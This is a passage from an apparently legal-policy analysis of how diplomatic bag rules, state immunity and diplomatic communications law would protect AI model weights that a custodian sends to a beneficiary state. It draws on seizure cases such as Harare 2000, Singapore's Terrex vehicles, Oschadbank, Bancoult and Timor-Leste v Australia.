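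The committee preferred that the government use its power to expel diplomats more often. Between June 1980 and April 1984, Britain had expelled only one Libyan diplomat, after he publicly approved of plans to kill two people in Britain, and it had never limited the size of the Libyan mission. Italy, by contrast, allowed Libya's mission there no more than 40 diplomats and 36 other staff. Higgins wanted governments to use both powers firmly, and not only against spies. She also called for closer cooperation between government departments and between countries' security services.

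The government accepted the committee's main recommendations in April 1985. According to a minister's answer in Hansard (1997), it then applied stricter standards in areas including the size of missions, the notification of new staff and the handling of diplomatic bags. It is less clear what changed for the bags. In November 1984, four months after the Dikko affair, another minister had told Parliament that officials checked incoming bags only for their external marks, and that virtually all other states did the same (Hansard, 1984).

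Expulsions and staff limits can deter an embassy from smuggling regularly, because it needs its staff and good relations with the host. They are less likely to stop a single shipment worth more to its government than a few diplomats' posts. If a beneficiary's embassy sent model weights home against the host's wishes, the host could expel the staff involved, but the weights would already be gone.

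### Harare, 2000

In March 2000 Zimbabwe held and then opened a seven-tonne British shipment at Harare airport, despite Britain's protests. Officials impounded it on a Saturday. The British minister Peter Hain said they did so at gunpoint, according to The Irish Times' *Britain recalls its envoy in new dispute with Zimbabwe*. British diplomats were still guarding the shipment on the Tuesday, ReliefWeb reported. On the Wednesday customs officers forced it open and found equipment to screen communications and tools to install it, according to *Southern Africa*, a bulletin from the United Nations' humanitarian news service, IRIN. Hain called the opening a grave breach of the Vienna Convention, and Britain recalled its envoy for consultations.

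Zimbabwe gave several justifications. Its foreign minister, Stan Mudenge, first said that Britain had refused to declare the contents and that his government had reasonable grounds for suspicion. The head of customs said that Britain had made a false declaration and that the goods were not for diplomatic use. Two weeks later Mudenge made a more legal argument, which appears in The Independent's *Harare accuses Hain of bid to topple Mugabe*. He wrote that the convention protects a "diplomatic bag" but not "diplomatic cargo", and that a shipment of that size was cargo.

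The distinction has some basis, because an embassy can also import goods for official use as ordinary freight, without the protection of a bag. But size does not determine which kind a shipment is. FCDO's *Diplomatic couriers and diplomatic bags*, the British government's guidance to embassies, points out that Article 27 sets no size limit. The article also does not require a declaration of the contents, and suspicion does not remove a bag's protection. The public exchange did not settle whether Britain had marked the crates as a diplomatic bag. If it had, Zimbabwe broke the convention by holding them, days before anyone forced them open. If they were ordinary official freight, customs officers had a much better case for inspecting them.

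The search did the same damage whether or not it was legal. British officials said the equipment was routine and protected the high commission's telephones and faxes from eavesdropping. Once the host country's officials had handled it, Britain could no longer be sure that nobody had tampered with it. A beneficiary would have the same problem with a drive or server that officials had opened, even if they returned it intact the next day. The diplomats guarding the equipment could not prevent the search, but their presence ensured that Britain knew about it.

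China's limits on bag size, by contrast, appear in a note sent to every embassy, so a government can divide or reroute a shipment before it leaves. A beneficiary planning to ship bulky hardware should ask each country on the route to state its limits in writing, or send only the drive, which is unlikely to exceed any size limit.

### Spain, 2013

Friendly countries also open each other's official bags. On 22 November 2013, Spanish officials opened two British government bags in transit, both clearly marked as containing official correspondence, according to Hansard's *Government Official Communications* (2013). British officials complained to the Spanish foreign ministry over the weekend, and the embassy in Madrid sent a written protest on the Monday. By the Wednesday, Spain had sent an explanation and promised that it would not happen again. The British statement did not include the explanation.

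Britain accused Spain of breaching "the principles underlying" the Vienna Convention, and also the principle of state immunity. It did not cite Article 40, which protects diplomatic bags in transit. Press reports placed the incident at the border with Gibraltar, a British territory with a governor and no embassy. This may explain the careful wording, because a bag sent between a governor and London does not obviously fit a rule about communication between a government and its missions abroad. The rule would not obviously cover a custodian's own parcels either.

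The protest worked quickly and may have prevented further openings. But Spain's assurance came days after its officials had opened the bags, and could not undo anything they had read. Copying a drive of model weights can take less than a day, so if the weights were sent in a single delivery, a later promise of better conduct would do little to protect them.

### Kerala and Beirut

In July 2020, Indian customs officers at Thiruvananthapuram airport in Kerala opened a consignment addressed to the United Arab Emirates' consulate and found about 30 kilograms of gold. A consulate representative was present, so the procedure was close to the supervised opening that the consular convention allows. The case did not end with one government accusing the other of breaking the law, but Indian officials disagreed afterwards about whether the consignment had counted as diplomatic baggage.

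In January 2025 an Iranian diplomat at Beirut airport refused to let security staff search two small bags. Lebanese officials suspected that the flight was carrying money for Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group that Iran supports. The Iranian embassy said in writing that the bags held documents and banknotes for its running costs, and Lebanon relied on that description and let them in unopened. A beneficiary might accept a similar compromise for a drive, though telling a transit state what is in the bag would also alert its intelligence service to which bag to watch.

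### What incidents cannot show

Police found Louk because he made a noise, and Dikko because his assistant was looking out of a window. Griffiths also described an Italian courier in Paris whose bags were too heavy for the airport porters and turned out to contain 2,000 watches. The known cases therefore tend to involve cargo that was large, heavy or alive. A drive is small, light and silent, so cases like these provide little evidence of how often governments might secretly move data in a bag, or how often others might find it.

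Successful smuggling usually leaves no public record. Hansard records that in March 1984, a month before the shooting in London, a minister told Parliament that the government could not be certain that weapons were not entering Britain in diplomatic bags, because it was not allowed to look. In evidence reprinted by the Senate Judiciary Committee, the Foreign Office said that it learned of improper contents about once a year, usually drugs, and sometimes because the head of the mission reported them. It thought that very few breaches were detected and that "the scale of abuse can only be guessed at".

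Some cases come to light only through a government's own papers. The Mail & Guardian found a handwritten memo by an official of South Africa's apartheid government, who wondered whether the national airline knew what it sometimes carried in sealed diplomatic bags. The official had in mind a South African airliner that crashed in 1987 after a fire on board, and worried that an accident could also lead to exposure. The newspaper also cites a confession that bags were used to smuggle sensitive and often dangerous equipment.

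Interference by receiving states is at least as hard to count. The Foreign Office said that some countries had, for short periods, denied British bags the treatment Britain gave theirs, but it did not name the countries or explain what they had done. Britain knew about these incidents and chose not to publicise them. Openings that the sending state never noticed would be missing even from its private files.

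## State property seized in transit outside a bag

Governments send most of their property abroad as ordinary cargo. Army vehicles, banknotes and paintings travel on commercial ships and in trucks, and the rules on diplomatic bags do not cover them. Article 40 would not protect a drive of model weights if a beneficiary state shipped it this way, or if customs officers decided that its badly labelled box was not a diplomatic bag. Unless a transit agreement covered the drive, its main protection would be state immunity.

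### Government use and commercial use

Under the older, absolute rule of state immunity, foreign courts could not seize a state's property, whatever the state used it for. Many countries now follow a restrictive rule instead. *State Immunity in Commercial Disputes* (Woo, 2016) explains that under this rule a state has no immunity in disputes over its commercial transactions or for property it uses commercially. A navy's fuel is protected, but oil that a government is shipping to a buyer probably is not.

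The same drive could be classified either way, depending on how the state plans to use the model. If a health ministry will run the model in public hospitals, the drive is in government use. If the ministry plans to sell access to companies, a creditor could argue that the drive is commercial property.

The state also has to own what it wants to protect. Janig (2025), in *State Immunity from Non-Judicial Measures of Constraint*, points out that immunity depends on property rights, which usually come from the law of the place where the property is. A developer might keep all rights in the weights and give the beneficiary only a licence to use them. The beneficiary should therefore make sure it owns at least the physical drive before it leaves the custodian's vault.

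### The 2004 Convention

The fullest written version of these rules is the UN General Assembly's *United Nations Convention on Jurisdictional Immunities of States and Their Property* (2004). Four of its articles limit what a court may do to a foreign state's property:

- Article 18 applies before judgment, when a claimant may want a court to hold property so that it cannot leave the country. The court may do so only if the owner state has expressly consented or has set the property aside to pay that claim.
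- Article 19 applies after judgment. It adds a third ground, which is that the property is in commercial use, is in the court's own country and has a connection with the state body that lost the case.
- Article 20 separates consent to be sued from consent to seizure, so a state that has agreed to the first has not agreed to the second.
- Article 21 lists property that a court may not treat as commercial. It covers the property of embassies and other missions, including their bank accounts, military property, central bank property, and cultural heritage, archives and exhibits that are not for sale.

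Article 18 matters most for cargo in transit, because the cargo will usually be gone by the time a claimant gets a judgment. Norway and the Netherlands have narrowed the article for themselves and would let their courts hold property in commercial use before judgment. Under Article 21, even military property loses protection if the state has expressly consented to its seizure, and governments that borrow abroad often sign broad waivers of immunity.

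Model weights are not on the Article 21 list. Weights for a defence ministry would count as military property, but a civilian ministry would have to rely on the general test of government use. Under Article 16, if a dispute arises over a ship's cargo, a certificate signed by the owner state's diplomatic representative serves as evidence that the cargo is governmental and non-commercial. A beneficiary could send a similar certificate with its drive, although a customs officer would have no duty to accept it.

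The convention would also limit an unwilling developer's legal options. Under Article 14, a court may hear a claim that a foreign state has infringed copyright or similar rights in the court's own country, but Article 18 would prevent the court from seizing the drive while it heard the case.

But the convention is not in force, because it needs 30 parties. The United Nations listed 25 parties and 28 signatories in August 2025, and the Dutch Treaty Database still listed 25 parties a year later. China, India, Russia and Britain have signed but not ratified it, and the United States has not signed.

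Courts nevertheless use the text as evidence of customary law. In 2012 the International Court of Justice ruled that Italy had violated customary law by allowing a legal charge on Villa Vigoni, a cultural centre on Lake Como that Germany owned and used for non-commercial government purposes. The court set out conditions for seizure similar to those in Article 19, but it did not decide whether every part of that article was already customary law.

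### Customs officers and police

The convention probably does not apply when a customs officer seizes a state's cargo on suspicion of an export offence. Article 1 limits the convention to immunity from "the jurisdiction of the courts of another State", and a customs officer is not a court. The International Law Commission's commentary on Article 18, which Janig quotes, says that the article covers measures against property only if they are linked to a judicial proceeding. When the UN General Assembly adopted the convention, it also recorded a general understanding that the text does not cover criminal proceedings.

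Customary law might still protect the cargo, and Janig describes two schools of thought. One holds that states are immune because they are equals, so immunity must bind every branch of government. On this view, it would be strange if a customs officer could hold a foreign army's cargo when a judge could not. The other holds that states have only ever accepted immunity from courts. Robert Jennings and Arthur Watts took this second view in the 1992 edition of *Oppenheim's International Law*, a standard treatise. They found no general rule exempting state-owned property from the local government's actions, and thought such property "liable to temporary seizure".

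Most of the recent argument is about money. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, more than 30 governments froze about €300 billion of the Russian central bank's assets without going through a court. Janig examined how states had reacted to this and earlier freezes, and concluded that custom does give state property immunity from executive action. In 2012, for example, the Asian-African Legal Consultative Organization, then with 48 member states, condemned sanctions on central banks as a violation of state immunity. Austria's foreign ministry relied on immunity when it advised that Vienna's authorities could not enforce an expropriation order against a foreign state whose building stood above a planned underground line. Britain also invoked immunity when Spain opened British official bags in 2013.

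Janig also found that almost no government was willing to say that immunity does not apply. A leaked European Union paper argued instead that immunity allows restrictions that are temporary, reversible and not confiscatory.

This evidence is suggestive but thin. Many of the protests came from Iran, Russia and other governments under sanctions, which had strong reason to claim immunity. The governments that froze the assets may have kept quiet about immunity because their lawyers saw no benefit in taking a position. Janig accepts that much depends on whether one starts from a state's control of its own territory or from its duty to leave other states alone.

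Even if Janig is right, the protection is much weaker than a diplomatic bag's. He argues for a public policy exception that would let officials hold foreign state property to prevent a crime, to investigate a crime against the state or to avert a threat to public safety. The property would need a sufficient connection to the crime or threat, and officials could hold it only while the danger lasted. A transit state that called a model a cyberweapon could try to justify a seizure under that exception.

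### Singapore's armoured vehicles in Hong Kong

Singapore has little room for military exercises, so its army trains abroad, including in Taiwan. In November 2016 nine of its Terrex armoured troop carriers were on their way home from the Taiwanese port of Kaohsiung on a commercial ship. On 23 November, Hong Kong customs officers ordered the vehicles off the ship and detained them.

The legal ground for the seizure was a missing licence. Hong Kong Customs says that munitions need a licence even if they are only passing through Hong Kong. Singapore had left the permits to the shipping line, APL, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Update on Delay in Shipment of the SAF's Terrex ICVs* (2016). Prosecutors later alleged that the shipping papers had described the troop carriers as civilian vehicles, according to The Star's *Singapore troop carriers seized in Hong Kong were labelled as civilian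 vehicles* (2018).

There may also have been a political reason. Hong Kong Free Press' *Hong Kong customs chief says Singapore gov't never part of investigation* (2017) cites an earlier news agency report that mainland Chinese authorities had tipped off Hong Kong about the shipment while it was in the port of Xiamen. After the seizure, Beijing warned other countries against military ties with Taiwan, according to Malay Mail (2017). The customs commissioner, Roy Tang, said his officers had acted only on Hong Kong law.

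Singapore's defence minister, Ng Eng Hen, told Parliament on 9 January 2017 that the vehicles belonged to the government and so were "immune from any measures of constraint abroad", even on a commercial ship (Ministry of Defence, Singapore, *Oral reply by Minister for Defence Dr Ng Eng Hen*, 2017). He said any breach of port rules by APL was a matter between APL and Hong Kong and did not affect Singapore's rights. Singapore had claimed immunity several times through its lawyers and its consul-general, and the prime minister had written to Hong Kong's chief executive.

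Singapore's claim is better evidence of customary law than most of the protests over frozen assets, because Singapore was not under sanctions and applied the rule directly to customs officers. But Hong Kong did not clearly accept the claim. Tang announced the vehicles' return on 24 January in the Hong Kong Government's *Hong Kong Customs responds to media enquiries on strategic commodities issue* (2017). He said the investigation was complete and did not mention immunity.

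Eugene Tan, a law professor in Singapore, had expected Hong Kong to return the vehicles because it followed the absolute rule of immunity. That rule determines which property is protected, and nobody doubted that army vehicles were in government use, but it does not determine whether immunity binds customs officers. Tan's position, summarised in Singapore Management University's *Terrex vehicles* (2017), was milder than his government's. He thought detaining the vehicles "longer than is necessary" would be a flagrant infringement of sovereignty, which implies that Hong Kong could hold them for some time.

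Tang told reporters that two months was not particularly long, given the number of items involved. He added that Singapore had never been under investigation. After he agreed to release the vehicles, the shipping company still had to apply for departure permits. The vehicles left on 27 January, 65 days after the seizure, and reached Singapore three days later.

In April 2019 a Hong Kong court convicted APL and the ship's captain of carrying the vehicles without a licence. The South China Morning Post's *Shipping agent APL and Chinese captain fined HK$99,000* reports that the captain also received a suspended prison sentence. The fines came to less than a thousandth of the vehicles' value, which prosecutors put at more than HK$136 million. The conviction shows that Hong Kong had a real licensing ground for the seizure, whatever its motives. Prosecutors won the case long after Hong Kong had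 returned the vehicles, so they did not need to keep them for the trial.

Singapore had followed the same shipping procedures for more than 30 years without a significant incident. It moved over 700 military platforms a year on commercial carriers and let shipping companies choose the routes and ports. Ng said sending everything direct would cost three to four times as much. For its most sensitive equipment, Singapore had sometimes chartered whole ships, ordered direct voyages or put guards on board. A drive is so small that sending it direct costs little more than a plane ticket, so a beneficiary has no good reason to let a freight company choose its route.

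### Oschadbank's cash in Hungary

On 5 March 2026 (6 March in some reports), Hungary's counterterrorism police stopped two vans near Budapest that belonged to Oschadbank, a Ukrainian state-owned bank. The vans were carrying $40 million, €35 million and 9 kilograms of gold from Raiffeisen Bank in Austria to Ukraine. The police detained the seven employees with the convoy and seized the cargo. According to bne IntelliNews' *Hungary quietly returns seized assets to Ukrainian bank* (2026), this was a regular transport that the Hungarian authorities had authorised in advance.

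The official ground was suspected money laundering. The Hungarian investigative journalist Szabolcs Panyi, citing unnamed sources, reported that intelligence officials had hoped to find weapons in the vans and provoke a conflict with Ukraine before Hungary's election on 12 April. According to Panyi, when they found none, the government asked the tax and customs authority to justify the operation retroactively. The government's next steps are at least consistent with his account.

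Four days after the police seized the assets, the governing party's majority in parliament approved a law that let the state hold them for up to 60 days. European Pravda's *Photos released of bank assets returned to Ukraine by Hungary* (2026) describes the law more strongly, as enabling confiscation. Since a parliament can change the law after a seizure, as this one did, a beneficiary that checked a transit state's law before sending a drive could not rely on it staying the same.

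Hungary released the employees first. On 6 May, 62 days after the seizure, the outgoing government handed over the money and gold in Budapest. The bank's representatives checked the contents and packaging and confirmed that everything was there.

It is doubtful that state immunity protected this cargo. The cash belonged to a bank, which is legally separate from the Ukrainian treasury. Under Article 2 of the 2004 Convention, a state-owned body counts as the state only if it is entitled to exercise sovereign authority and is actually doing so. Buying banknotes and gold from another bank looks like ordinary commerce. Article 21 protects central bank property, but Ukraine's central bank is a different institution, the National Bank of Ukraine.

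Ukraine could reply that supplying foreign currency in wartime, when its airports are closed, is a public service. That argument would be stronger if the bank had been carrying the cash on behalf of the National Bank or the treasury. If it meant to supply its own customers, the use was probably commercial. The bank's chairman, Yurii Katsion, complained that Hungary had violated "numerous international norms" but did not specifically mention immunity.

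The criminal allegation weakened the bank's position further. American prosecutors had charged a similar bank, Turkey's state-owned Halkbank, with conspiring to evade sanctions on Iran. In 2023 the US Supreme Court held that the American immunity statute applies only to civil cases (White & Case, 2023). It sent the case back to a lower court, which decided in 2024 that older judge-made law did not protect Halkbank either. Keitner (2022) had already argued that foreign state-owned companies have no immunity from criminal proceedings, at least over their commercial activities. Hungary's law, as Janig quotes it, protects foreign state property from "judicial enforcement", which does not obviously include a police seizure.

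Many governments would find it natural for a state-owned technology company to receive and run an AI model. After the Oschadbank case, it would be safer for a ministry to own the drive in transit and hand it to the company once it reaches the home country.

### Seizures for creditors

Private creditors have also stopped state property abroad, and immunity from courts applies more directly in these cases. Argentina defaulted on its foreign bonds in 2001, and an investment fund, NML Capital, later won court judgments for payment. On 2 October 2012 a court in Ghana ordered the Argentine navy's training ship, the ARA *Libertad*, to stay in the port of Tema. The ship was there on an official visit, but the judge held that Argentina had waived its immunity in the bond documents.

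Argentina took Ghana to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea and asked for an urgent order. About a month later, on 15 December, the tribunal ordered Ghana to release the ship unconditionally because warships have immunity even in port. The ship sailed on 19 December. Ghana's Supreme Court ruled the following year that the lower court had been wrong.

The Swiss case ended much faster. In November 2005, more than 50 French paintings from Moscow's Pushkin Museum were leaving Switzerland by truck after an exhibition. Noga, a Geneva trading company that claimed Russia owed it money, obtained an order to seize them, and officials stopped the trucks. Within days the Swiss government overrode the order, saying that international law protected a state's cultural property. Switzerland did not join the 2004 Convention until 2010, so the government was relying on customary international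 law.

A Swiss law that took effect in June 2005 offers a way to avoid such disputes. A museum can apply for a return guarantee before a borrowed work arrives. If the guarantee is granted, nobody can make a legal claim to the work while it is in the country. A custodian's host state or a transit state could give the same kind of guarantee for a drive.

### How the property was released

| Property | Owner | Carrier | Ground for seizure | Days held | How release came |
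|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine armoured vehicles, Hong Kong, 2016 | Singapore's government | Commercial ship | No licence for munitions in transit | 65 | Customs closed its investigation after Singapore's protests |
| Cash and gold, Hungary, 2026 | State-owned bank | The bank's own vans | Suspected money laundering | 62 | The outgoing government returned them after an election |
| Naval training ship, Ghana, 2012 | Argentina's government | None (the ship itself) | Court order for a creditor | 78 | An international tribunal ordered it |
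| Museum paintings, Switzerland, 2005 | Russia's government | Trucks | Seizure order for a creditor | A few days | The Swiss government ordered it |

In both creditor cases, release came from an authority that applied international law and could override the original order. Singapore and Ukraine do not appear to have obtained any ruling on immunity, and got their property back when the government holding it chose to return it. Argentina could go to the Hamburg tribunal only because it and Ghana had both joined the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which lets the tribunal order a ship's release before the main dispute is decided. No comparable tribunal exists for a drive seized at an airport, but a transit agreement could name an arbitrator with the power to order its release within days.

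All four owners recovered their property, and the delay did limited damage to most of them. Singapore's vehicles were for training, had no sensitive equipment, and were still useful two months later. At an interest rate of 4%, losing the use of about $80 million for two months would have cost Oschadbank roughly half a million dollars.

Model weights would lose value much faster. A two-month detention would use up about 30% to 50% of the lead over open models that Hedlin cites, even if the drive came back untouched. If the beneficiary needed the model because a supplier had cut it off during a cyberattack, two months might be too late.

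A full return would also reassure a beneficiary less than it did Oschadbank, because someone might have copied the drive. The custodian could at least shorten the delay by sending a second drive by another route while the seizing government still held the first.

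## Electronic messages and data: court rulings and expert opinion

A beneficiary could avoid airports by sending the model weights over the internet. At one gigabit per second, a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours. Customs officers cannot detain the file, but a government that controls a cable or server on the route may be able to copy it without anyone noticing.

The governments that wrote the Vienna Convention in 1961 had letters, telegrams and pouches in mind. How well the Convention protects an electronic file depends on whether the file counts as official correspondence or as part of an embassy's archives, and whether encryption makes it a kind of diplomatic bag. It also depends on which countries' cables carry the file and whether a private company stores it on the way.

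### Electronic files and the Tallinn Manual

The convention makes an embassy's archives and documents inviolable but does not define "archives". Lawyers broadly agree that the term includes electronic files. Denza prefers to rely on the rule's clear intention "to cover all physical items storing information" rather than list every kind of storage device. Austria's government declared in 2024 that electronic archives and correspondence are inviolable, according to *Diplomatic and consular law* by CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited cyber defence research centre.

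The centre also hosted work on the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a 2017 book in which a group of experts set out how existing international law applies to cyber operations. The book does not bind states because, as CCDCOE's *Tallinn Manual* states, it represents only the experts' views. According to Jensen's summary, *The Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), Rule 41 makes an embassy's electronic archives, documents and official correspondence inviolable, and Rule 42 requires the host to permit and protect the embassy's free electronic communication for official purposes. The experts accepted both rules but disagreed about how far the protection extends.

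| Issue | What the experts thought |
|---|---|
| Remote operations against computers inside an embassy | A majority thought the embassy's inviolability rules them out |
| Third states' duty to respect embassy premises | Evenly divided |
| Third states' duty to respect electronic archives and correspondence | A majority thought they have one |
| Material that private people submit to an embassy | A majority would protect it |
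| An embassy's messages to anyone other than its own government | A majority would protect them |
| Embassy material that somebody has already leaked | A majority thought it loses protection |

The majority's view of messages to outsiders would help with the first stage of a transfer, when the custodian sends the file to the beneficiary's embassy. But a government that wanted to intercept the file could cite the minority, and a court would not have to follow either group.

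### The leaked cable in Bancoult

In 2010 Britain created a marine reserve around the Chagos Islands, whose inhabitants it had removed in the early 1970s. Olivier Bancoult, who chairs a group that represents them, argued in court that officials had wanted the reserve because it would stop the islanders from returning. His main evidence was a cable that the US embassy in London had apparently sent to Washington in May 2009, describing a meeting with British officials. WikiLeaks had passed it to newspapers, which published it. The British government objected that an English court could not use the cable without violating the embassy's archives.

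In the UK Supreme Court's *R (on the application of Bancoult No 3) v Secretary of State* (2018), all seven judges held that the lower court should have admitted the cable. Nobody had shown that the leaked copy came from the embassy's own files, and it could have come from the State Department or another recipient. Publication had in any case destroyed its confidentiality. Bancoult still lost, because five judges thought the cable would not have changed the outcome.

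The judges also said that the host's courts normally may not use an embassy document as evidence if someone took it from the archives without permission and it has stayed out of the public domain. Lord Sumption, with whom the majority agreed, said that a document is part of the archives if the embassy's staff control it. An electronic file qualifies if they control access to it. Its origin and contents do not matter, so a file that an outsider sent to the embassy can qualify. But the convention does not protect the files of the sending state's other departments.

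This reasoning helps a beneficiary whose embassy collects the weights, because once embassy staff control the file, the host cannot easily object that it contains numbers instead of dispatches. If a ministry at home downloaded the weights directly from the custodian, no embassy would have controlled them, and the rule on archives would not apply. Collecting the weights through the embassy therefore has a legal purpose, even if it adds nothing technically.

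The judges took different views of what happens after an embassy sends a document home. Lord Mance held that the State Department's copy of the cable was no longer part of the London embassy's archives. According to the UK Supreme Court's press summary, Lady Hale thought that an embassy could keep control by restricting further use, for example with a confidentiality marking. Lord Sumption accepted that the terms on which a document was sent could preserve control, but left open which terms would be enough. An embassy that forwards weights would be wise to attach written limits on who may copy or use them.

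Bancoult is a precedent only in Britain. The case was also about a leak, so the judges did not have to decide whether a government may intercept a file in transit. Lord Mance also left open the possibility of a security exception. He mentioned a Canadian case from the 1940s in which prosecutors used papers that a defector had taken from the Soviet embassy. The court relied partly on a state's right of self-preservation. Lord Mance called the decision controversial, but a host state that regarded an AI model as a serious threat could cite it.

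### Correspondence, coded messages and bags

Once the embassy sends the file, the rule on official correspondence is more relevant. Lord Sumption explained that the drafters added this rule to cover the interception of messages sent without a courier or a bag, because such messages might not belong to the archives when they are intercepted. He also noted that in 1990 Germany's Federal Court had applied a similar principle, under the consular convention, to evidence from monitored telephone lines. The protection is therefore not limited to paper documents.

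Whether model weights count as correspondence is less clear. A diplomatic bag may carry articles for official use, but the rule on correspondence does not mention articles. A hostile government could argue that two terabytes of numbers are a product being delivered to a customer rather than correspondence. The beneficiary could reply that the convention separately protects an embassy's free communication "for all official purposes", and that this phrase is broad enough to cover sending a file its government needs. The reply is reasonable, but no court appears to have considered it. Weights on a drive in a properly marked bag have firmer legal protection than the same weights sent over a cable.

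Encrypting the file does not make it a diplomatic bag, although in both cases outsiders can see that something is travelling but cannot read it. A bag consists of packages with visible external marks, and Articles 27 and 40 deal with coded messages separately from bags. The drafters would not have needed both rules if they had thought of a coded telegram as a kind of bag.

In some respects the beneficiary loses little by this. Article 27 makes official correspondence inviolable, but for bags it only forbids the host to open or detain them, so Britain's argument for scanning bags from outside would not justify reading a message. The Tallinn experts also agreed that a host may not block or slow an embassy's connection, which would be the electronic equivalent of detaining a bag.

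The lack of marks is a bigger disadvantage. A customs officer can see that a bag is diplomatic, but a government that records everything passing through a cable may not know that it has recorded an embassy's file. The embassy could tell the countries on the route which internet addresses it uses, which would give them notice of its rights but also show their intelligence services which traffic to keep.

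An intelligence service could copy an encrypted file without opening it and store the copy until it obtained the key or broke the encryption. In the meantime, it could claim that the correspondence remained inviolate because it had read nothing. This would be a strained reading of a convention that expressly allows messages in cipher, because recording a message to read it later defeats the purpose of protecting it. But the convention does not specify whether storing an unread copy is a violation.

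### Cables through third states

Data often crosses countries that neither the sender nor the recipient has chosen. Internet providers select the route, may split a file between several routes, and can change them during a transfer. An embassy sending a file may therefore not know which governments owe the file protection.

Article 40 requires third states to give official messages in transit the same freedom and protection as the receiving state does. The Tallinn Manual applies this to data, concluding that neither receiving nor third states may intercept embassies' and consulates' electronic communications in transit (quoted in Raab-Gray and Marelli, *Inviolability in the digital era*, 2025). Moulin, in *The rules disconnected from territorial integrity*, agrees about data in transit but argues that third states remain free to spy on diplomatic data stored on a computer. CCDCOE notes that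 the Tallinn experts were divided over material stored on private servers.

How an embassy sends the weights may therefore affect their legal protection. If it opens a direct connection to its capital, the file is in transit until it arrives. If it uploads the file to a storage service in a third country for a ministry to download the next day, the file is arguably at rest overnight, and Moulin's reading would let that country copy it. Ordinary email also waits on servers along the way. The convention has no definition of "transit" that settles how long a file may wait, so a direct connection is safer.

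Article 40 requires countries on the route to give messages the same protection that the host actually gives them. If the host already intercepts the embassy's messages, a country on the route might argue that it need not treat them any better. One government's breach would then excuse another's, which the drafters can hardly have intended.

A third state might also stop the traffic. The constitution of the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency to which most states belong, lets a member suspend international telecommunications, including traffic in transit, if it immediately notifies the other members. It can limit the suspension to certain kinds of correspondence. A government that used this power against one embassy's messages would have trouble reconciling that with Article 40. The embassy would have a weaker complaint if the government suspended a whole service for a few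 days, just as a courier would if a country closed its airspace to everyone.

A satellite link would avoid foreign cables, but the embassy needs the host's consent to install a transmitter. The link also would not prevent interception, because receivers across a wide area may be able to record the satellite's signal.

Diplomatic law matters here because general international law does little to restrict spying. The Tallinn experts agreed that peacetime cyber espionage does not in itself violate international law, although the method used might. According to Jensen, a majority thought that copying another state's data remotely broke no rule, while a few thought that a sufficiently severe theft could. But a majority thought that an agent who enters a country and copies data from a government computer with a USB drive breaches its sovereignty. A transit state that taps a cable on its own territory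 does not enter another state's territory, so the beneficiary would have to rely mainly on Article 40.

### Does routine interception weaken the rule?

Governments have intercepted each other's diplomatic messages on a very large scale. From 1970 the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries, and read many of those countries' messages. Journalists published the full story only in 2020. A sceptic could argue that the rule against intercepting diplomatic messages has lost much of its force because it is so widely broken.

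CCDCOE, following the Tallinn Manual, holds that the obligation survives despite spying on embassies, because governments that discover such spying regularly condemn it, while those responsible offer no legal justification. This is a good argument that the rule is still law, since a custom changes when states openly act on a new rule and claim a right to do so, and states that spy on embassies almost never claim one. Their silence may be tactical, because a government that defended interception would be admitting to it and inviting others to do the same.

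But the legal answer does not make the file any safer. A state cannot retaliate against a breach it has not noticed. Crypto AG's customers, for example, kept buying its machines for decades. Copying data leaves no broken seal and does not have to delay a message, so reciprocity probably protects electronic traffic even less than it protects bags.

Labat and Burke, in *The Protection of Diplomatic Correspondence in the Digital Age*, ask whether the convention is still adequate given the constant risk of unauthorised access to diplomatic files, including by non-state actors such as WikiLeaks. The convention binds states, so an outside group that obtained the weights would not breach it. The host has a duty to protect the embassy's communications, but Jensen explains that under Rule 42 it does not have to monitor networks or act before it knows of a threat. Rewriting the convention to mention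 data would remove some doubts about its scope, but interception would be just as hard to detect. A beneficiary should assume that someone will record whatever it sends over a public network.

### State data in a lawyer's office

A treaty protects an embassy's files, but in Timor-Leste v. Australia, Timor-Leste tried to protect data that a private lawyer was holding for it outside any embassy. On 3 December 2013, officers of ASIO, Australia's security intelligence agency, searched the lawyer's office in Canberra and took documents and electronic data. The Australian Attorney-General had approved the search on national security grounds. Timor-Leste was then in arbitration with Australia over a treaty on the Timor Sea, where both countries had oil and gas interests.

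Two weeks later, Timor-Leste took the case to the International Court of Justice and asked for urgent protection. It claimed that the material was its property and therefore inviolable. Australia answered that there was no general principle of immunity or inviolability for state papers. *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2014), the Court's order of 3 March, did not settle that disagreement. At this stage the judges needed only to find that Timor-Leste had a plausible right, and they chose a narrower one than it had claimed.

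The judges reasoned that a state in arbitration or negotiations with another state would expect to prepare its case without interference from that state. It therefore has a plausible right to communicate confidentially with its lawyers about the dispute. The judges suggested that this right might follow from the sovereign equality of states. They did not mention the Vienna Convention in their reasoning, because the material had not come from an embassy.

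The court voted twelve to four to order Australia to keep the material and any copies under seal, and to ensure that nobody used the contents to Timor-Leste's disadvantage. It voted fifteen to one to order Australia not to interfere with Timor-Leste's communications with its lawyers about the arbitration and related matters. It did not grant Timor-Leste's requests to have the material moved into the court's custody, to receive a list of all copies, or to have the copies destroyed.

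Australia had argued that an order was unnecessary because its Attorney-General had promised in writing to keep the material away from anyone involved in the arbitration or negotiations. The judges presumed he would keep his word, but the promise allowed officials to use the material for national security purposes, so information could still have reached other people. LSJ, an Australian legal journal, wrote that the court had treated the promise sceptically and that it remained unclear whether international law contains a national security exception to a state's legal confidentiality.

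The International Court of Justice never ruled on whether the seizure was legal. Australia offered to return the material in March 2015 and returned it, still sealed, on 12 May. Timor-Leste then dropped the case. The court's order closing the proceedings, *Questions relating to the Seizure and Detention of Certain Documents and Data* (2015), records that Timor-Leste regarded the return as an implicit admission that Australia had violated its rights, and that Australia denied the return implied this.

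The right that the court found plausible would rarely cover model weights, because it concerns legal advice in a dispute between two states. The court's reasoning about harm is more useful to a beneficiary seeking an urgent order over a seized drive. The judges thought that a breach of confidentiality might be impossible to remedy, since disclosure cannot be undone, and the beneficiary could make the same argument.

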